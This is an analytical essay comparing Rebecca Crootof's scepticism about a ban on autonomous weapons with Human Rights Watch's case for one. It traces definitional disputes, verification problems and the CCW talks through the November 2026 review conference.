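Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), with Bonnie Docherty as lead writer, answered critics who wanted an exact definition before any negotiations. It found that most states with public positions already agreed on the essentials, namely that the weapons did not exist yet, would be lethal, and would lack human control, most likely over selecting and engaging targets. It argued that treaty negotiators settle exact definitions last. The first draft of the mine ban treaty took its definition from an earlier protocol, and delegates were still debating it at the final conference. States began the cluster munitions talks by committing to ban those "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians"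 and left the definition to the end. Early drafts of Protocol IV had only the basic elements of its final definition.

Talks on a ban can start without an agreed definition, as the blinding laser talks did. But the delegates in 1995 knew roughly which devices they were discussing, and their late arguments over the word "specifically" concerned borderline cases. A late definition of autonomous weapons could decide whether more than twenty navies keep their missile defences. Cluster munitions are a closer parallel, because many armies already had them when talks began, but the strongest military powers stayed out of the resulting treaty. Governments can also easily agree that a weapon does not exist, because they are then agreeing that the ban would cover nothing they own.

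### One gun under both definitions

The Phalanx, a ship's gun, tracks nearby objects and checks whether each is approaching, could manoeuvre to hit the ship and is moving within a set range of speeds. It fires at those that meet all three conditions unless someone overrides it. Under Crootof's definition it is an autonomous weapon, even when the crew authorises every shot. Human Rights Watch considered it a precursor, since its task was narrow and defensive and a person could stop it. Because they disagree about the definition, more facts about the gun would not settle the matter.

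Human Rights Watch's position is harder to defend, because it insisted in *Making the Case* that people must control individual attacks and that control over a weapon's design and deployment is not enough. Nobody controls the individual attack when the Phalanx runs under Aegis in casualty mode. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons systems as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs", which fits the Phalanx whenever it fires without human input. This wording is closer to Crootof's than the organisation's earlier wording was, though she would count the gun as an autonomous weapon in every mode.

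### Where to set the threshold

Crootof argued that a ban with a high threshold for autonomy would leave out too many weapons, while states would be unwilling to join one with a low threshold. Her example of a high threshold was a 2011 British doctrine note, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding and called everything below that "automated". Under this definition, Britain could promise not to use autonomous weapons without giving up anything it had or was likely to build. Crootof also cited a paradox that Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo had pointed out. Campaigners object that robots cannot make human judgments, but a machine that reasoned as well as a person presumably could. A ban with the British threshold would therefore cover only the machines to which that objection least applies.

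The philosopher Peter Asaro defined autonomous weapons broadly, as any automated system that can start using lethal force without a person's specific and deliberate decision. By Crootof's reading, this includes even the crudest landmine. Exempting purely defensive weapons from a ban based on this definition would bring in more states, but she warned that it would undermine other aims of the campaign, such as discouraging investment in autonomy and stopping its spread.

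Some supporters of a ban accept that it would need exceptions for weapons already in use. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion article by a long-time supporter who testified at the CCW in April 2016, proposes that states first agree on the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, then list exceptions. These would include Aegis and Iron Dome, and any state seeking a further exception would have to show that it could control the weapon. The ban could then allow missile defences without classifying them as non-autonomous.

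Crootof's dilemma is strongest when a treaty sorts weapons by degree of autonomy alone. A treaty could also sort them by target, allowing weapons that shoot at missiles and banning those that target people. Crootof left targets out of her definition because she saw them as a question of use, though she thought they might matter a good deal in regulation. Under such a treaty, states could keep the Phalanx, so its existence would not be evidence that they would refuse to join.

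### Why outsiders could not check

Verification would be difficult under either definition. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* concedes that a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by "little more than a few lines of code or a switch", which its owner could remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. Aegis poses the same problem, since an inspector on deck would see the same gun in all four of its modes. The aftermath of an attack would not help much either. Laser blindness is fairly direct evidence of the weapon, but, as Crootof noted, a bullet from an autonomous sentry gun causes the same injury as one from a human sentry.

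Under Crootof's definition, an inspector would need to examine the software to find out what the weapon could do. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, the inspector would need to know what the operator was doing at the moment of the attack and whether that amounted to meaningful control. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a ban would be easier to enforce than regulations, because any use would be a breach and nobody would have to check whether it met any conditions. That is true of weapons that observers can recognise, but with an autonomous weapon they would first have to prove that it was the banned kind.

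Protocol IV works without inspections, probably because states have little to gain by cheating. A ban on autonomous weapons would need more trust. If switching a weapon to autonomous mode could save a ship, each navy would have to believe that its rivals had disabled that mode on their own ships.

### Use since 2015

The most direct recent claim about a weapon choosing its own targets comes from Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at Edinburgh, whom Fleming (2025) interviewed in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*. Bhuta said that the drones with which Ukraine struck deep inside Russia in June 2025 used machine learning to "select, identify and strike targets" on preprogrammed instructions. He gave no technical evidence and did not say whether planners had chosen the particular targets beforehand. If they had, the drones were semi-autonomous by Crootof's definition.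 If the instructions described only a type of target, the drones were autonomous in the same way as the Harpy. Bhuta later said that states were likely to deploy weapons "capable of making decisions to kill" in future, so he apparently did not put the June drones in that class.

Drones with autonomous terminal guidance steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight. If a pilot has already picked the target, they are semi-autonomous on Crootof's scale, and even thousands of them would not support her claim that autonomous weapons were already in use. Loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target, can be autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Harpy finds radars to attack on its own, but a munition whose operator picks the target from a video feed is semi-autonomous.

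Official statements are broader and contain less about targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the military adoption of AI "a global phenomenon", evident in how parties to conflicts behave. But military AI includes digital tools that are not weapons, so its spread does not show that weapons are selecting targets.

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to bring together and improve military drone operations. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, described its task as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) covered in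 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. These plans are good evidence that the United States values autonomy and intends to buy more of it, but they do not show that its drones choose targets, because a drone can fly itself while a person makes that choice.

None of this can confirm Crootof's 2015 claim that autonomous weapons were already in use, which depends on the weapons of that time. By her definition, the claim holds because of the ship defences, the Harpy and the PMK-2. It may even have been true for decades, since Fleming traces weapons that automatically find and attack targets back to the Fido, an American torpedo that homed in on German U-boats by sound from 1943. But the older such weapons are, the less we can infer from them about whether states would give up the new kind that campaigners feared.

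Later events are more relevant to Crootof's prediction that states would not give up autonomy in weapons once it had proved useful. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* also warned that many countries would be reluctant to give up the technology once they had it, and concluded that they should ban it before acquiring it. If Ukraine's drones did choose their own targets in June 2025 without meaningful human control, a ban agreed now would come too late to be preemptive, even by Human Rights Watch's definition.

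## Replies from Docherty and others, and what states have done

Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch who also teaches at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, answered Crootof indirectly. She was the lead writer of the December 2016 report *Making the Case*. The report lists Crootof's June 2015 article in a footnote among works that prefer regulation to a ban, and replies to them all together. On blinding lasers, Human Rights Watch repeated its earlier position, which Crootof had already criticised for not addressing whether states would give up such a weapon. The report's rebuttals on regulation, timing and feasibility come closest to answering her.

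### The rebuttals of 2016

Some critics of a ban wanted rules allowing autonomous weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes. Human Rights Watch replied that armies rarely keep to such limits once they have a weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies later used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. A repressive government or an armed group might also acquire autonomous weapons and override the software that restrained them.

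The example of cluster munitions shows that armies use weapons more widely than the weapons' defenders predict. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because no treaty dealt specifically with cluster munitions until 2008. The submarine rules of the 1930s, which Crootof includes in her own history, are a better example, because nearly all the naval powers broke them in the Second World War. But the military pressure that led them to break the rules would probably have defeated a complete ban on submarines too, so although the case shows that regulation can fail, it isn't an argument for a ban.

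The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had argued that it was too early to rule out technology that might make targeting more precise. Human Rights Watch answered with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The organisation argued that autonomous weapons threatened such damage to civilians, that nobody could prove whether a technical fix would work, and that a treaty would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

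However, the precautionary argument included only the costs of negotiating and implementing the treaty. For a government that expects the weapon to save its ships, the main drawback of a ban is having to do without the weapon, and Crootof's case depends on that drawback.

On feasibility, Human Rights Watch replied that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties had also called those treaties impossible. It cited a 2015 survey in which 67 percent of respondents wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons, and it listed fourteen states that had called for one, including Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba. The list did not include the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Israel or South Korea, the countries behind most of Crootof's examples of weapons in service. The earlier treaties show that sceptics can be wrong about whether a ban is possible, but they give less reason to expect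 that the states with the most to lose will join.

The organisation also expected a ban to stigmatise the weapons and so influence governments that stayed outside the treaty. America's 2014 promise on landmines offers some support for this. Such influence would be a partial answer to Crootof, who judged a ban partly by whether the main producers had signed it.

### Crootof's alternative

Crootof preferred a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on general principles and then add protocols on particular weapons or uses as they learn more. The CCW has this form. Governments could begin without deciding whether the Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon or writing permanent rules for a technology whose uses she thought were far from understood. The drawback, which Human Rights Watch raised about waiting, is that armies can buy and deploy the weapons while diplomats are still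 discussing the protocols.

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof still described a successful ban as unlikely and possibly even harmful. She asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that looks like a war crime but that nobody intended. She and Docherty agreed about much of this problem. In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch argued that commanders often could not foresee or prevent what such a weapon did, that its programmers would rarely have intended the crime, and that the legal immunity of governments and their contractors would be an obstacle for victims who sued.

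Docherty took this gap as a reason to ban the weapons. Crootof proposed to fill it by making states responsible under international law for serious violations caused by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch had considered a different remedy, compensation without proof of fault, and objected that paying victims does not assign moral blame or punish anyone. That objection only partly applies to Crootof's proposal, because a finding that a state broke the law assigns blame, though it punishes no individual.

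Crootof also examined the campaigners' main standard in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She thought the phrase was popular partly because it was vague, and argued that it should require at least as much as the existing law on targeting. Otherwise states might agree on a new standard weaker than the rules they already had.

### From a full ban to a mixed treaty

By 2020 the campaign was asking for something closer to what Crootof wanted. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, as well as weapons that select human targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. All other weapons the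 treaty covered would remain legal, subject to rules that kept them under human control.

This partly solves Crootof's problem of where to set the threshold. A ship's gun that fires at missiles would fall under the treaty, but a navy could keep it if the crew retained meaningful control. Campaigners could therefore use a broad definition, close to Crootof's, without asking more than twenty navies to give up their defences. But the proposal would still ban autonomous weapons that target people, and some armies may want those weapons very much.

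The argument also relied less on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch now wrote that "no single source constitutes a model response" and took each element from a different body of law. The idea of a general duty came from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which first states that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and then gives detailed rules. Human Rights Watch cited the mine ban treaty to show the importance of control, since the treaty prohibits mines that a victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. It based the argument from dignity on human rights law.

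The report cited Protocol IV as evidence that states can ban one use of a new technology and leave its other uses alone. Lasers are still common in eye surgery, and armies still use them against equipment. The report called blinding lasers "a narrower class" but concluded from the parallels that such prohibitions are feasible and effective. Crootof doubted that states would want to separate banned from permitted uses for a weapon that did what no other could. She had never disputed that they could do so for lasers, and a longer list of legal models does not answer her doubt.

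Docherty came closer to Crootof's main point in a January 2024 interview with The Harvard Gazette. She called the laser ban "a good parallel" but added that autonomous weapons were "a much broader category". Asked why efforts to ban them had failed so far, she said that most countries seeking non-binding rules or none were working on such weapons and wanted to stay free to use them. She also said that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions could show documented harm, which moves people to act, and that world politics had become more conservative.

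The first of these explanations is close to the one Crootof gave in 2015. Docherty still drew a different conclusion, saying she was optimistic that states would adopt a treaty within a few years, partly because the forum had changed. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states decide by majority vote, had voted 164 to five to ask the secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons.

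### Other scholars on the precedent

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who support binding rules, also thought the campaign was relying too much on the past. Their *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) compared its strategy and the weapons it opposed with those of the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They found that the campaigners had largely reused an old strategy for a weapon it did not fit. A landmine or a blinding laser is a distinct object, but autonomy is a function that engineers can build into many weapons. The argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians could also stop being true as machines improve.

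Rosert and Sauer would have put more weight on human dignity, an objection that does not depend on how accurate the weapon is, and would have asked states to commit to human control. Their advice supports Crootof's premise that the lack of a clear, narrow category makes the laser ban a poor guide. But they saw the mismatch mainly as a flaw in strategy that campaigners could correct, whereas Crootof thought the weapons were too useful for a ban to succeed, however campaigners argued for it. The 2020 proposal already contained most of what Rosert and Sauer recommended, so the talks since then have been a partial test of who was right.

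Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed past successes and failures in arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They asked whether states would want to restrain a weapon and whether restraint could work in practice. In their view, the first depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value, and the second on factors such as how clear the limit is, whether states can verify compliance and how many states have to take part. They thought a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible but that narrower agreements might succeed.

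Scharre and Lamberth agree with Crootof about military value, clarity and verification. They disagree with her about horror, which she thought mattered little except for stirring up the public. If they are right, revulsion at being killed by a machine could outweigh a modest military advantage, though probably not a large one.

### The expert talks from 2016 to 2026

In December 2016, the CCW's review conference created the formal group of experts that both Crootof and Human Rights Watch had wanted. In November 2023, according to a UN document (2025), states told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group could therefore draft rules for three years while its members still disagreed about whether the rules would be binding.

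The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put forward a draft in 2024 that delegates revised during the talks. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" makes this a test of capability, like Crootof's definition. Delegates agreed to it only provisionally, having accepted that nothing was final until everything was. Human Rights Watch was right in 2016 that talks could go a long way without a settled definition, but the definition that emerged was more like Crootof's than the organisation's own at the time.

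The draft also combined prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch welcomed that structure in its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but complained that the first five paragraphs of the relevant part largely repeated existing law. It wanted a ban on systems that target people. The British campaign group Article 36 wrote in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that such a ban was critical for protecting civilians, but it expected no progress on one soon.

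Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international coalition of campaign groups. The first 42 included France and Germany, which have large arms industries. But the draft would not have banned the weapons campaigners most wanted to ban, so the states' support is weak evidence against Crootof, who expected states to accept rules that required little of them.

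Docherty spoke to the group at its last session, on 1 September 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she called the structure of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework". The ICRC was also positive, writing in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft reflected areas where states' views had converged.

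The chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The group weakened the text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final version "significantly watered down", and Løvold blames the United States and Russia.

### The decision of November 2026

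The states then had to decide what to do with the report at the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries from different regions had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*; by the campaign's count, 98 governments wanted binding rules.

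None of this could overcome the consensus rule. Russia held up the conference on the first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. One proposal would have kept the talks roughly where they were by replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the phrase from the expert group's 2023 mandate.

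Løvold reports that a proposal appeared on Friday for a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". It sounds like Crootof's idea of setting general terms first and details later, but it was dropped before morning. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with its own protocols. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

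The majority kept making concessions after midnight. It changed the framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and finally to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still provided for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. Its head of delegation was said to have insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

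The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The instrument's legal force is still undecided. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work should settle which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows but can regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it disappointing.

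According to Løvold, American and Russian delegates both weakened the text during the week, and the outcome gives either country a veto over binding rules in the CCW. In 1995 the American delegation also opposed a ban at first, but it then proposed a definition narrow enough for it to accept and joined the ban. In 2026 the other delegations narrowed the text until Washington and Moscow could accept it, and that version no longer contained a ban.

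That fits Crootof's prediction that states with useful autonomous weapons would resist giving them up. But it is imperfect evidence, because under a consensus rule one or two governments can produce this result whatever the rest think, and they may have motives other than the weapons' military value. Article 36 had predicted in 2025 that a veto by Russia, the United States or others was "bordering on likely".

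Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The convention also has a little-used way to start negotiations within it. Stop Killer Robots explained in August 2026 that Article 8 lets any state propose a new protocol in writing and requires a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. The campaign's count of 98 supporters is well above 65, but it may include countries outside the CCW, and a government that speaks in favour of a treaty may still be unwilling to start negotiations despite Russian and American objections.
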